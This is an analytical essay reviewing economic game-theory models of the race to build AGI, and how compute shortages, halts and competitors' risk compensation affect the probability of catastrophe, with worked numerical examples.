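In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Devoting more resources to speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Devoting more to safety makes doom (an existential catastrophe) less likely, but it also slows the arrival of AGI. Being first is very valuable, while doom harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

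When more firms compete, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, so the race becomes faster and more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, yet they still race. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it stayed out, so it may as well take part and hope to win (UChicago Harris, 2026).

Suppose six equal firms are racing. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, doom costs every firm 1, and the first system to arrive has a 30 percent chance of causing doom. Each firm then expects 0.7/6 − 0.3, or about −0.18, so all six would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while the other five carry on expects −0.3, which is worse. The difference of about 0.12 is the firm's chance of a safe win, which is its one-in-six chance of arriving first times the 70 percent chance that the first system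 is safe. The expected cost of doom is the same whether the firm stays or leaves, so even a tenfold increase in that cost would not persuade it to leave. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe similarly cancels out of the decision about when to deploy AGI.

The arithmetic assumes that one more competitor doesn't change the risk. If the sixth firm's entry raised the chance of doom from 30 to 40 percent, its expected payoff from racing would be 0.6/6 − 0.4 = −0.3, the same as from staying out. Firms in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues affect the risk through their spending on safety, so how bad doom would be for them can still influence how they divide their resources.

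Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. The effect on conditional doom risk, the chance that AGI brings doom once it arrives, depends on the number of firms. Extra resources can lower this risk when there are few firms because, according to UChicago Harris, developers can spend more on safety alongside capability, but they raise it when the number of firms is above the critical number.

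A shortage has the opposite effects. It delays AGI regardless of the number of firms, but with few firms it can also make AGI more likely to bring doom when it arrives. This complicates Bueno de Mesquita's point in the same account that firms may support industry-wide rules because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A shared limit on compute is one such constraint, and it could reduce safety when there are few firms.

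Fudenberg and Koh classify both this model and the precipice model as static games. Each lab makes a single decision, so the model cannot represent a lab that postpones its most compute-intensive work because it expects chips to be plentiful again in a year. It therefore fits a cut in compute that lasts the whole race better than a temporary shortage.

### How scarcity can change the split

A small example produces the same pattern, although its formulas are simpler assumptions and do not come from the paper. Each of *n* firms has resources *R* and puts a share *z* of them into speed. This gives it a success rate of *zR* a year, as in Loury's patent race. Its system is safe with probability 1 − *z*, the share it spends on safety. A safe win is again worth 1, doom costs every firm 1, and the firms discount the future at a yearly rate *r*. In equilibrium they all choose the *z* that solves

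*r* + ((*n* − 1)*R* − 4*r*)*z* − (3*n* − 1)*Rz*² = 0

A system is unsafe with probability *z*, so this share is also the probability of disaster once AGI arrives. The table shows the effect of a shortage that cuts *R* from 40 to 20 percent a year, with *r* at 10 percent.

| Firms | Expected value of AGI to each firm before the cut | Expected wait for AGI | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
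| 2 | 0.16 | 5.6 to 10.8 years | 22.4% to 23.2% |
| 3 | 0 | 3.3 to 6.7 years | 25.0%, unchanged |
| 6 | −0.17 | 1.5 to 3.0 years | 28.7% to 28.1% |

Speed helps a firm beat its rivals and also brings AGI forward for everyone. A uniform cut in computing resources slows the race, which makes the arrival date matter more because speed can save more waiting. In a race between two firms, both expect to gain from AGI, so they respond to the cut by moving resources from safety to speed. When six firms compete, they expect to lose from AGI, so they move resources from speed to safety to delay it. If the firms didn't discount the future, the arrival date wouldn't matter to them, and the cut wouldn't change how they split resources between safety and speed.

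The shortage can lower the risk over the next few years even where it raises the eventual risk. With two firms, it lowers the chance of doom within five years from 13 to 9 percent, because AGI is less likely to have arrived by then.

The cut changes the eventual disaster probability by less than one percentage point in every row, while adding a third firm to two raises it by 2.6 points. If a shortage drives a firm out, the firm's exit could therefore affect this probability more than the loss of compute does. For example, if a shortage halves the total compute of three firms, and one leaves and the other two take over its chips, the disaster probability falls from 25 to 22.7 percent.

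Changes in the number of firms are easy to confuse with changes in resources per firm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed, but each extra firm also leaves less for the others. In Gan's contest over arrival dates, labs keep their own compute when another lab joins.

### When compute costs more

A shortage may also raise the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A lab's chance of winning is its performance divided by all labs' total performance. This is a ratio contest, so cutting every lab's performance by the same percentage leaves their chances of winning unchanged.

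If a lab spends *X*ₚ of compute on performance and *X*ₛ on safety, it gets

performance *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β

safety *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α × *p*^(−θ)

Here *s* is the odds that the lab's system causes no disaster, so *s* = 4 means four to one, or a 20 percent chance of disaster. The exponents β and α measure how strongly performance and safety respond to compute, and *A* and *B* are constants. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. At θ = 1, doubling performance halves the odds of a safe outcome unless the lab spends more on safety.

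Jensen and colleagues find that, when labs are identical, a higher common price makes disaster less likely if and only if θ > α/β. To see why, suppose that a lab halves its spending on both performance and safety. The odds of a safe outcome are then multiplied by

(1/2)^(α − θβ)

This is greater than 1 when θβ is greater than α. In that case, the lab has less compute for safety, but its system is also weaker, which reduces the danger by more than the lost safety work increases it.

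The condition depends on θ as well as on β and α, although the paper loosely summarizes it as performance scaling faster than safety. If θ is zero, a price rise never helps, however quickly performance grows with compute. The paper's introduction states the condition in reverse, but its formal claim agrees with the calculation above.

The next table gives two examples, one on each side of the dividing line. Both have two labs with α = β = 0.5, the values in the paper's illustration, which put the dividing line at θ = 1. Only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and a disaster is no worse for a lab than losing. In each example, *A* is set so that the disaster probability starts at 20 percent. The table shows the equilibria before and after the price of compute doubles, calculated from the model's payoffs. In both examples, the labs respond by buying about half as much compute.

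| θ | Share of compute spent on safety | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% to 36% | 20% to 22.1% |
| 1 | 40%, unchanged | 20%, unchanged |
| 1.5 | 50% to 46% | 20% to 18.8% |

At θ = 0.5, halving both kinds of spending would raise the disaster probability to 22.9 percent. The labs respond by giving safety a larger share of their compute, which reverses only part of the increase. At θ = 1.5, the same halving would lower the probability to 17.4 percent, but the labs reverse part of this reduction by moving compute to performance.

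In this model, the share that labs spend on safety therefore rises and falls with the danger. If they spend a larger share after a price rise, the race has become more dangerous, though an observer might conclude from the spending that the shortage had made it safer.

Rationing compute gives almost the same results as a price rise. If each lab receives half as much compute and must use all of it, the disaster probability becomes 22.0 percent at θ = 0.5 and 18.8 percent at θ = 1.5.

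Jensen and colleagues could not solve their general model with algebra. Instead, they had a computer update each lab's spending in response to the other's until neither changed, and then checked their claims at many parameter values. They describe the results as robust observations, not mathematical proofs. Labs in the model cannot enter or leave the race, so the model cannot show what happens if a shortage bankrupts one.

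The result for a common price does not carry over to unequal prices. When only one lab's compute becomes cheaper, a small advantage can make disaster more likely, while a very large one lets that lab stay ahead and still pay for a high level of safety. Real shortages may well affect labs unequally. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites a company filing in which Anthropic reports that most of its compute comes from multi-year commitments made well in advance. A price rise might affect a lab with such contracts much later than a rival that buys at current prices.

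### What would have to be measured

The two results are compatible because they concern different effects of a shortage. In the example with two, three and six firms, safety depends on how a firm divides its resources, not on how much it has. This corresponds to θ = α/β, the case where Jensen and colleagues find that a price rise has no effect. Risk in the example changes only because AGI takes longer to arrive. The model of Jensen and colleagues has no arrival dates, so risk changes there only because a smaller budget buys a different combination of performance and safety. A real shortage could have both effects, and they could change risk in opposite directions. With two firms and θ above α/β, for instance, the longer wait would favour speed, while the weaker systems would be easier to make safe.

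Predicting the combined effect would require estimates of α, β and θ. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments in which performance follows a power law in compute, as their equation for *p* assumes. They found much less evidence about safety, from a few benchmarks published in 2021 and 2022. A power law on a benchmark for harmless answers may also be weak evidence about the odds of a catastrophe, which *s* represents. θ is probably the hardest to estimate, since that would require comparing systems that differ in performance but received the same amount of safety work.

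In Gan's model, a shortage that halved every use of compute would slow capability research by 29 percent, as before, but would not slow safety learning, because learning depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount it receives. If learning depended on the amount, it would slow by about 15 percent under Gan's formula. Neither figure comes from observing a lab during a shortage.

Data on how labs divide their compute would help, but they are hard to interpret. Gan reports that Anthropic used about 6 percent of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. Some safety research also advances capability, so labs cannot fully separate the two even when they report honestly. A change in safety's share would also not be enough to tell whether risk had risen or fallen, as the price example shows.

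Labs also use compute to serve customers, which neither race model includes. On Gan's figures, paying customers account for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending. A lab could absorb part of a shortage by cutting service to customers instead of research, and the shortage would then cause less delay than its size suggests.

Gan considers whether a lab should take extra compute for safety from customers or from capability research. A lab that wants to protect safety research during a shortage faces the same choice. Taking compute from capability research delays the services that a finished system would provide. In Gan's scenario, this causes the smaller loss if customers could use less than 63.5 percent of the lab's compute once development ends, because they then lose relatively little from the delay. Above that level, taking compute from customers causes the smaller loss.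 The threshold assumes that compute keeps growing, so a shortage would probably change it.

To tell which side of the critical number an industry is on, we would need to know how much firms value a safe win, how much harm they think doom would do them and how heavily they discount the future. In the example with equal firms, the critical number is 2 + 1/*d*, where *d* is the harm of doom to a firm relative to the value of a safe win. The critical number is three when *d* is 1 and four when *d* is 0.5, so a moderate disagreement about *d* could reverse the predicted effect of a shortage on an industry with three or four leading labs. We could not tell which side the industry is on by seeing that the firms race, because they race on both sides.

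## Safety knowledge gained during a delay

A delay can change the probability of disaster even if every lab then resumes exactly as before. Safety research may continue while the labs wait, which makes later systems safer, but the systems already in use stay dangerous in the meantime. Whether the delay helps depends on how fast the labs learn, when the delay comes and whether their stock of chips keeps growing. The calculations below hold the labs' behaviour fixed to isolate these effects, although labs might speed up once development became safer.

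### How the danger builds up

The distinction between state hazard and step hazard comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Toby Ord later used the name "transition risk" for the second kind, as Binder (2021) notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*. Gan combines the two in one formula:

hazard per month = (*h* + *k* × *f*) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard of the current system, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and *f* is how fast capability grows. *S* is safety knowledge, the accumulated results of safety research. Both *h* and *k* are the values without any safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Each additional 0.69 of *S* halves the hazard.

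If labs learn nothing, slower development is more dangerous, because it adds months of state hazard and leaves the total step hazard unchanged.

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) apply the same reasoning to technological progress in general. They argue that stopping progress is not safe if risky technology already exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive. In their model, faster development brings protective technologies sooner and makes society richer, and a richer society will pay more for safety.

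The case for a halt and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument about acceleration concern different kinds of delay, so the two need not conflict. An earlier version of their paper considers a "sector-neutral" acceleration, which speeds up every kind of technology, including protective technology. In Gan's model, safety knowledge grows with time even while capability stands still. A halt that also stopped safety research would lose that growth.

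In Gan's scenario, labs that spend their usual 5 percent of compute on safety add 0.086 to *S* each month, which reduces every later hazard by 8.3 percent. After a year, later hazards are 36 percent of what they would have been. Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because labs also learn from studying the systems they have deployed.

### The effect of a halt

Suppose that all labs halt for δ months and then follow the same development path as before, at the same speed and with the same division of compute. Three quantities determine what happens to the danger:

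- *m*, the learning rate, is the safety knowledge that labs gain per month of the halt. (It is unrelated to decisiveness, which also had the letter *m*.)
- *w* is the state hazard per month when the halt begins, after allowing for existing safety knowledge.
- *A* is the hazard still ahead, meaning all the state and step hazard that would accumulate from that date to the end of development without a halt.

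During the halt there is no step hazard. State hazard starts at *w* and falls as the labs learn, reaching *w* × e^(−*mu*) after *u* months. Adding this up over the halt gives

*w* × (1 − e^(−*m*δ))/*m*

When development resumes, the labs have *m*δ more safety knowledge at every stage than they would have had. This multiplies the hazard still ahead by e^(−*m*δ) and so removes *A* × (1 − e^(−*m*δ)). Subtracting what the halt removes from what it adds gives the change in cumulative hazard:

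−[(1 − e^(−*m*δ))/*m*] × [*mA* − *w*]

The second bracket compares the benefit and harm of waiting. During a short wait, new knowledge removes *mA* of later hazard per month, while the current systems add *w*. The halt lowers the probability of disaster if *mA* is larger than *w*. The *V* in Gan's racing condition compares the same two effects for a small change in speed.

The first bracket converts the length of the halt into effective months. It is smaller than δ because the later months of a halt matter less. By then, knowledge has reduced both the danger of current systems and the danger still ahead.

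If the labs learn nothing during the delay, *m* is zero. The first bracket then approaches δ and the second becomes −*w*, so cumulative hazard rises by δ*w*. This increase comes entirely from longer exposure to the systems already in use.

### From 75 to 40 percent

In Gan's scenario, uninterrupted development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in disaster. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, because 1 − e^(−1.386) is 0.75. At the start, all of that hazard is still ahead, so *A* is 1.386. The first systems are not very dangerous, and *w* is only 0.00235 a month.

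Now suppose that all labs halt for 12 months at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual rate and compute frozen. The second bracket is

0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.00235 = 0.117

The 12 months count as 7.48 effective months, so cumulative hazard falls by 7.48 × 0.117, or 0.875. That leaves 0.511, which corresponds to a 40 percent probability of disaster. The halt itself adds less than 0.02 of hazard.

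Both percentages are inputs to the scenario, not estimates. The AI Futures Project supplied them as judgments in a worked example, and Gan chose the learning rate at which a halt would lower the first to the second. The project gave the 40 percent figure for a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, and Gan represented that system as a 12-month halt. The calculation shows how much labs would have to learn for a halt to have this effect, but it is not evidence that they would learn that much.

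Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard. The probability would fall only to 67 percent if the labs learned at a quarter of Gan's rate during the halt, and it would rise to just under 76 percent if they learned nothing. An early halt would raise the probability only if the learning rate *m* were below *w*/*A*, or 0.0017 a month, which is about a fiftieth of Gan's rate.

How the labs use their compute during the halt matters almost as much. Moving all their capability research compute to safety would let them learn 2.16 times as fast as usual and lower the probability of disaster to 15 percent. Using all their compute to serve customers would halve their usual rate of learning, and the probability would fall only to 57 percent.

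### Halts that come later

A chip shortage or other outside event may not happen at the safest time. The next table gives the formula's results for the same 12-month halt at different dates, again with compute frozen and safety research continuing at its usual rate.

| Start of the halt | Hazard still ahead, *A* | Current state hazard, *w* | Disaster probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.002 | 40% |
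| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.018 | 52% |
| Month 15 | 1.05 | 0.051 | 67% |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.183 | 90% |

By month 17, the labs have dangerous systems in use and little development left that new safety knowledge could make safer. Each month of waiting then adds 0.183 of hazard and initially removes only 0.057. In Gan's scenario, the value of waiting turns negative at month 15.9, or at month 16.7 if labs move their research compute to safety.

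These dates depend on the assumptions that labs learn equally fast at every stage and that what they learn from early systems still applies to later ones. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) questions the first assumption. Researchers can test a finished system directly and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects very rapid safety progress for a few weeks or months after AGI becomes available, followed by about a year of slower but still fast progress. On this view, the best time for a short pause is after labs have built AGI but before they deploy it widely.

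Gan tests both assumptions for a 12-month halt in which research compute goes to safety. If learning becomes three times as fast by the end of development, starting the halt immediately is still best. If half of all knowledge becomes obsolete during development, the best start is month 2.1, but the improvement over starting immediately is negligible. With both changes, the best start is month 9.2, and the disaster probability is 27 percent instead of 30. The gain from waiting is small because development in the meantime carries its own risk. But Gan's model doesn't include a sudden burst of learning when AGI arrives, so it doesn't show whether Bostrom's late pause would be better.

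### How long waiting remains worthwhile

Bostrom and Binder each ask how long a single decision-maker should wait before launching superintelligence. Their conditions have the same form as Gan's comparison between *mA* and *w*.

In Binder's model, waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to other extinction risks. Bostrom summarizes the solution as waiting until the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the background hazard. If the launch risk falls at a constant proportional rate, this means launching when it reaches

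background hazard / (background hazard + rate at which launch risk falls)

If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year and safety work reduces launch risk by a tenth of its current level each year, delay lowers total risk as long as launch risk is above about 1 percent, because another year of safety work then removes more risk than the background hazard adds.

Bostrom replaces extinction from other causes with ordinary death. The model assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400. The corresponding annual death rates are 1/40 and 1/1,400. Expected lifespan is longest if the launch happens when its risk has fallen to

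(1/40 − 1/1,400) / (1/40 + *r*)

where *r* is the continuous rate at which the launch risk falls. If that risk falls by 10 percent a year, *r* is 0.105 and the threshold is about 19 percent. Starting from a 50 percent risk, it takes a little over nine years to get there. Starting from 15 percent, it is best to launch immediately.

Bostrom's standard is much less favourable to delay because he counts everyone who dies of disease and old age during it. A further year would still reduce the disaster probability below 19 percent, but more people would die during that year than the extra safety would save on average, so a lower disaster probability does not by itself make a delay worthwhile. Bostrom considers only people alive today, and someone who also gives weight to future generations would accept a longer delay.

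### When compute keeps growing

The calculations for a halt so far assume that compute stops growing. If it keeps growing, labs in Gan's scenario have four times the compute when they resume after a year, and their research runs twice as fast. They finish 11 months after the restart instead of 18, so a 12-month halt postpones the end of development by only about five months.

This makes an early halt useful even if labs learn nothing. During a 12-month halt at the start, the first systems add 0.028 to the total hazard. Afterwards, labs move through the later stages faster and so spend less time with the more dangerous systems, which reduces the total by 0.201. The probability of disaster falls 4.7 percentage points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

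The halt lowers risk only if later systems are more dangerous than the first. If state hazard were the same at every level of capability, the halt would add risk by making the whole process longer. A late halt also adds risk, because it keeps a dangerous system in use for another year. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month halt without learning lowers the disaster probability if it begins before month 12.8 and raises it if it begins later. A halt that begins at month 15 raises it by 7.7 percentage points.

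When labs learn about safety over time, an early halt is less effective if compute keeps growing during it. Applying Gan's formulas to a 12-month halt at the start, with the usual rate of learning, gives a disaster probability of about 52 percent if compute grows and 40 percent if it is frozen. Labs restart with the same extra knowledge in both cases, but with more compute they go through the later stages faster and have less time to learn. By the end, labs whose compute grew have had only five more months for safety research than they would have had without a halt, compared with 12 more if compute is frozen.

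### The overhang objection

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that builds up while development is paused and allows very fast progress afterwards. Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause could backfire. Improved algorithms could build up in the same way. The world would also have less time to adapt to weaker systems before the strongest ones arrived.

Gan leaves this danger out of the calculation by assuming that step hazard is proportional to speed. A lab that advances twice as fast has twice the step hazard per month but needs half as many months, so the total hazard doesn't change. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth increases the total if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. This could happen, for instance, if labs had too little time to examine one system before building the next.

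Suppose that step hazard per month rises with the square of speed, while uninterrupted development still has a 75 percent chance of disaster. After a 12-month halt at the start with growing compute, the faster catch-up adds 0.287 of step hazard and saves only 0.201 of state hazard. If labs learn nothing, the halt now raises the disaster probability to about 78 percent instead of lowering it to 70 percent.

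With learning at Gan's rate, the same halt still lowers the probability, but only to about 59 percent. The overhang can therefore remove much of the benefit of an early halt without making it harmful, as long as safety research is productive. The square is only an illustration, and a steeper relationship would make the halt look worse. If governments could limit how fast labs used their new compute after a halt, they could keep the knowledge gained and avoid the rush.

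### Which case a chip shortage resembles

A chip shortage is closer to the case with frozen compute, because labs cannot stockpile unused chips. But labs would probably keep developing AI with the chips they have, so development would not stop completely.

The table compares the two kinds of halt with a shortage that stops all growth in compute for the first 12 months. During the shortage, labs keep dividing their compute as before, and afterwards growth resumes at its old rate. The figures for the shortage are new calculations from Gan's model, with step hazard proportional to speed. The column without learning uses adjusted values of *h* and *k*, so that uninterrupted development still has a 75 percent chance of disaster.

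| Event at the start | End of development | Disaster probability without learning | With learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 18 | 75% | 75% |
| Halt, compute frozen | Month 30 | 76% | 40% |
| Halt, compute keeps growing | Month 23 | 70% | 52% |
| Shortage, development continues | Month 25 | 81% | 63% |

The shortage delays the end of development by about seven months. It helps less than either halt because capability keeps advancing during the shortage, so labs gain less safety knowledge before they build more dangerous systems. If labs do not learn, the shortage is the most harmful of the three because it slows them at every later stage, so they spend longer with dangerous systems.

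Learning in Gan's model depends only on safety's share of compute, so the learning column assumes that a shortage doesn't slow safety research. If safety research needs more chips to make progress, the true figure would lie between 63 and 81 percent.

The calculation assumes that when the shortage ends, compute resumes its old growth rate from a lower level and is permanently a year behind. If manufacturers delivered the year of missing chips all at once, labs would catch up quickly, and the overhang objection would apply to the shortage as well.

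## How competitors respond once development has become safer

Safety knowledge gained during a halt makes every later system less dangerous. It also gives labs less reason to go slowly, because there is less danger to avoid while the prize for arriving first is as large as before. Economists call this kind of response risk compensation. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a classic case, the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 finding that drivers largely made up for safer cars by driving more dangerously. Such a response can cancel some or all of a safety gain, or even leave the overall risk higher than before.

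### Racing after a halt

In Gan's model of a contest over arrival dates, three racing labs accept another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. They reach that threshold with 50 percent of their compute in research.

If all three labs halt for 12 months at the start, with compute frozen and safety research continuing at its usual rate, the year of learning again reduces later hazard to 0.356 of what it would have been. The reduction in hazard from a further month of delay shrinks by the same factor, from 0.083 to 0.029. The hurdle stays at 0.083 because it depends only on the number of labs, the discount rate and the contest for the prize. Another month of delay now falls short of the hurdle, so the labs speed up.

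They stop only at 95 percent research, the most they can do while 5 percent of compute goes to safety. Even there, a month of delay would save just 0.033. Without a halt, development at that pace has a cumulative hazard of 1.683, compared with 1.386 at the usual pace. After the halt, which itself adds 0.018, the total is

0.356 × 1.683 + 0.018 = 0.617

The probability of disaster is then 46 percent, compared with 40 percent if the labs had stayed at 50 percent research. Because of the labs' response, the halt lowers the probability by 29 percentage points instead of 35.

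Gan does not combine a halt with the race, so these figures and those in the next table are new calculations from the paper's formulas.

| Length of halt | Research share afterwards | Disaster probability if behaviour is unchanged | Disaster probability with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1 month | 78% | 72% | 77% |
| 2 months | 95% | 69% | 76% |
| 4 months | 95% | 63% | 70% |
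| 12 months | 95% | 40% | 46% |

On these figures, a halt shorter than about 2.3 months makes the race more dangerous than no halt. Between 50 and 95 percent research, the hazard saved by a month of delay rises only from 0.083 to 0.092, so after even a small gain in knowledge, the labs have to speed up a great deal before another month of delay is worth accepting again. A halt of about 1.3 months brings them to their top speed. Beyond that point they cannot go any faster, so additional knowledge lowers the risk.

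The model probably exaggerates how much compute labs would move into research. At the usual pace, 45 percent of their compute serves customers, but none does when research takes 95 percent. The labs in Gan's model lose nothing by this, because their payoffs leave out revenue during development. A real lab that stopped serving customers would lose most of its income, so it would probably keep research well below 95 percent. For short halts, the predicted rise in risk depends on labs being able to raise research to that level.

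### Knowledge gained once and faster learning

Gan also tests the response in two ways that don't involve a halt. In the first, every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute. The labs respond by raising research from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the compute they have left, and the disaster probability falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. By the same formulas, it would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept research at 50 percent.

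The second test makes safety research more productive. With 25 percent more knowledge from each month of safety research, the disaster probability would fall from 75 to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace. But the labs raise research to 61 percent, so the probability falls only to 66 percent. For the larger improvements Gan tests, up to a doubling, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk.

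A four-month halt would also lower the probability to 63 percent if competitors kept the same pace, but their response raises it to 70 percent. Their response cancels seven of the 12 points of reduction, compared with three for the more productive research.

The two changes differ in how much they reduce the value of going slowly. More productive research leaves less hazard to remove, but each extra month also removes a larger share of what remains. These effects nearly cancel at the racing pace, where a 10 percent rise in productivity lowers the value of an extra month by only 2 percent. A halt gives the labs more knowledge but doesn't make their research faster, so the value of an extra month falls in proportion to the hazard. Labs that spent a halt building better tools for safety research would therefore have more reason to go slowly afterwards than labs that spent it fixing known problems.

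### Labs that can cut their precautions

Gan's model holds safety effort constant. If labs could choose it, they might raise or lower it in response. Gan points out that labs with no stake in serving customers would move compute from customers to safety. A lab that valued its customers might instead do less safety work of its own, relying on the knowledge gained during the halt. *Notes on risk compensation* calls this crowding out, to distinguish it from choosing more dangerous systems.

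The small race between labs A and B shows how crowding out can work, because there the safety level is the only thing a lab chooses. Suppose that knowledge gained during a delay multiplies the danger of any system by *q*. A system with safety level *a* then causes a disaster with probability *q*(1 − *a*), and A's expected payoff is

(1/2 + *b* − *a*) × (1 − *q*(1 − *a*))

When each lab chooses its best reply to the other, both settle at a safety level of 3/2 − 1/*q*, or at zero if that number is negative. With no new knowledge, *q* is 1 and the level is 1/2, as before. If new knowledge removes a fifth of the danger, *q* is 0.8 and the level falls to 1/4. The probability of disaster is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 percent. It was 50 percent before the delay and would have fallen to 40 percent if the labs had kept the same precautions.

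The labs drop all precautions once knowledge has removed a third of the danger, which raises the probability of disaster to 67 percent. They then have no precautions left to cut, so more knowledge lowers the risk. The probability returns to its starting level of 50 percent when knowledge has removed half the danger, and falls below that level only if knowledge removes more.

The result depends on whether the new knowledge reduces the same risk that precautions do. In the earlier example, research reduced a risk that precautions could not prevent, so the labs kept their precautions and the whole gain remained. Here the knowledge removes some of the risk that precautions would have prevented, so each precaution achieves less but takes just as long.

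### The decision to deploy

Competitors may also respond at the end of the race, when they decide whether to deploy a finished system. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, David Tan models two competitors, either of which can deploy AGI at any moment. The probability that it is safe rises with τ, the time spent on safety research:

*P* = 1 − e^(−λτ)

Here λ is the rate of learning. The probability is 39 percent when λτ is 0.5 and 50 percent when λτ is 0.7.

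Let *v* be the value of a safe AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, and *D* the cost of ruin to each competitor. If the follower gets no share of the value, the two payoffs are

deploying first: *Pv* − (1 − *P*)*D* − *I*

coming second: −(1 − *P*)*D*

Ruin costs a competitor the same whether it deploys or not, so the terms with *D* cancel. Deploying first is better whenever *v* is above *I*/*P*, however terrible ruin would be. But deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *v* is above (*I* + (1 − *P*)*D*)/*P*. Between those two values, competitors deploy at an expected loss because coming second would be even worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Subtracting the lower value from the higher gives its width:

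(1 − *P*)*D*/*P* = *D*/(e^(λτ) − 1)

The paper subtracts in the opposite order at one point, which would make the width negative, but the two thresholds themselves are correct.

If a longer wait raises λτ from 0.5 to 0.7, the width falls from 1.54*D* to 0.99*D*, and competitors are less likely to deploy at an expected loss. The value at which they deploy also falls, from 2.54*I* to 1.99*I*, because a prize that is more likely to be safe is worth taking sooner. This earlier deployment offsets part of the safety gain.

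How much of the safety gain competitors lose by deploying earlier depends on how fast the value of AGI grows. Suppose it grows at a continuous rate of 5 percent a month while capability research continues, λ (the rate at which safety research lowers the probability of ruin) is also 5 percent a month, and competitors would deploy after ten months without a halt. The probability of ruin is then 61 percent. An early four-month halt, with safety research continuing, would lower it to 50 percent if competitors still did ten months of capability research. But because development is now safer, they deploy after 7.7 months of capability research and 11.7 months of safety research. The probability of ruin is therefore 56 percent, and more than half of the gain is lost.

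If the value grew faster, the competitors would cut their capability research by less, and more of the gain would remain. If the value did not grow at all, they would deploy as soon as *P* reached *I*/*v*, a threshold the halt does not change. Their response would then offset the entire gain, unless the halt lasted beyond the date when *P* reached that threshold.

*D* cancels out because of a strong assumption that when one competitor holds back, its rival immediately deploys an equally dangerous system. If the rival would also wait and learn more, holding back would lower the chance of ruin, and the size of *D* would matter again. It matters in Gan's race because a lab that slows down reduces the total hazard even if its rivals don't.

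*D* also affects the decision again if each competitor believes that its own system is safer than its rival's, but then it makes deployment more attractive. Suppose that *I* is 1, *D* is 10, and a competitor thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and its rival's 45 percent. Deploying first then seems to reduce the expected loss from ruin by 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, and the lowest value at which the competitor deploys falls from 2 to 1. A halt in which competitors shared their safety methods and came to trust each other's systems as much as their own would raise it back to 2, so their response would add to the benefit of the delay.

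### Waiting to learn

The Gan and Tan models both assume that safety improves smoothly with time. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead models two states that move through three levels of knowledge about a technology. In each period, a state either waits or deploys a version that its knowledge allows, and then has some chance of reaching the next level. Until a state reaches the top level, where deployment is safe, its most capable version is more likely to cause a disaster than a weaker one that the state understands better.

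Learning can therefore make waiting worthwhile, but only when deploying the most capable version is dangerous enough. In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader starts at the second level and the follower at the first. If a state's most capable version has more than about a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and, if the follower catches up, deploy only the weaker version. Below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy their most capable version.

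Safer technology can make disaster more likely overall because competitors become less cautious. In the example, when each deployment carries a 21 percent risk of disaster, the overall probability is only about 4 percent because the states rarely take that risk. When the risk per deployment is 16 percent, the overall probability is about 17 percent. The 4 percent figure assumes that the states reach the safest equilibrium available, which real rivals might fail to do.

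A halt can raise or lower the overall risk in this model, depending on what it stops. If it stops capability research while safety research makes existing versions somewhat safer, it resembles the move from 21 to 16 percent and could raise the overall risk. If it only bars deployment and both states keep learning, they may pass through the dangerous levels before either can deploy. Each state in the example has a 25 percent chance of advancing per period, so a four-period bar gives the leader a 68 percent chance of reaching the safe level. Even with the risk at 16 percent per deployment, the bar lowers the overall disaster probability from 17 to about 4 percent, because one state has probably mastered the technology by the time they can deploy, though neither has become more patient.

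### When the response cancels the whole gain

Competitors who were already being careful have the most room to take more risks in response. In Stafford and colleagues' example, safety improvements backfire because they lead states to stop waiting. When enmity is higher, states are more likely to be deploying their riskiest versions already, so safer technology is more likely to reduce the overall risk.

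The same pattern appears in Gan's race if a head start matters half as much. The labs then start at 8 percent research, with a 49 percent probability of disaster. A 12-month halt would lower that probability to 23 percent if the labs kept the same pace. The hurdle is lower, but it still exceeds the 0.033 that a month of delay would save at full speed. The labs go to 95 percent research, and the probability ends up at 46 percent, as it did in the fiercer race. This response cancels almost all of the gain, although such a large jump in research again requires that labs lose nothing by abandoning their customers.

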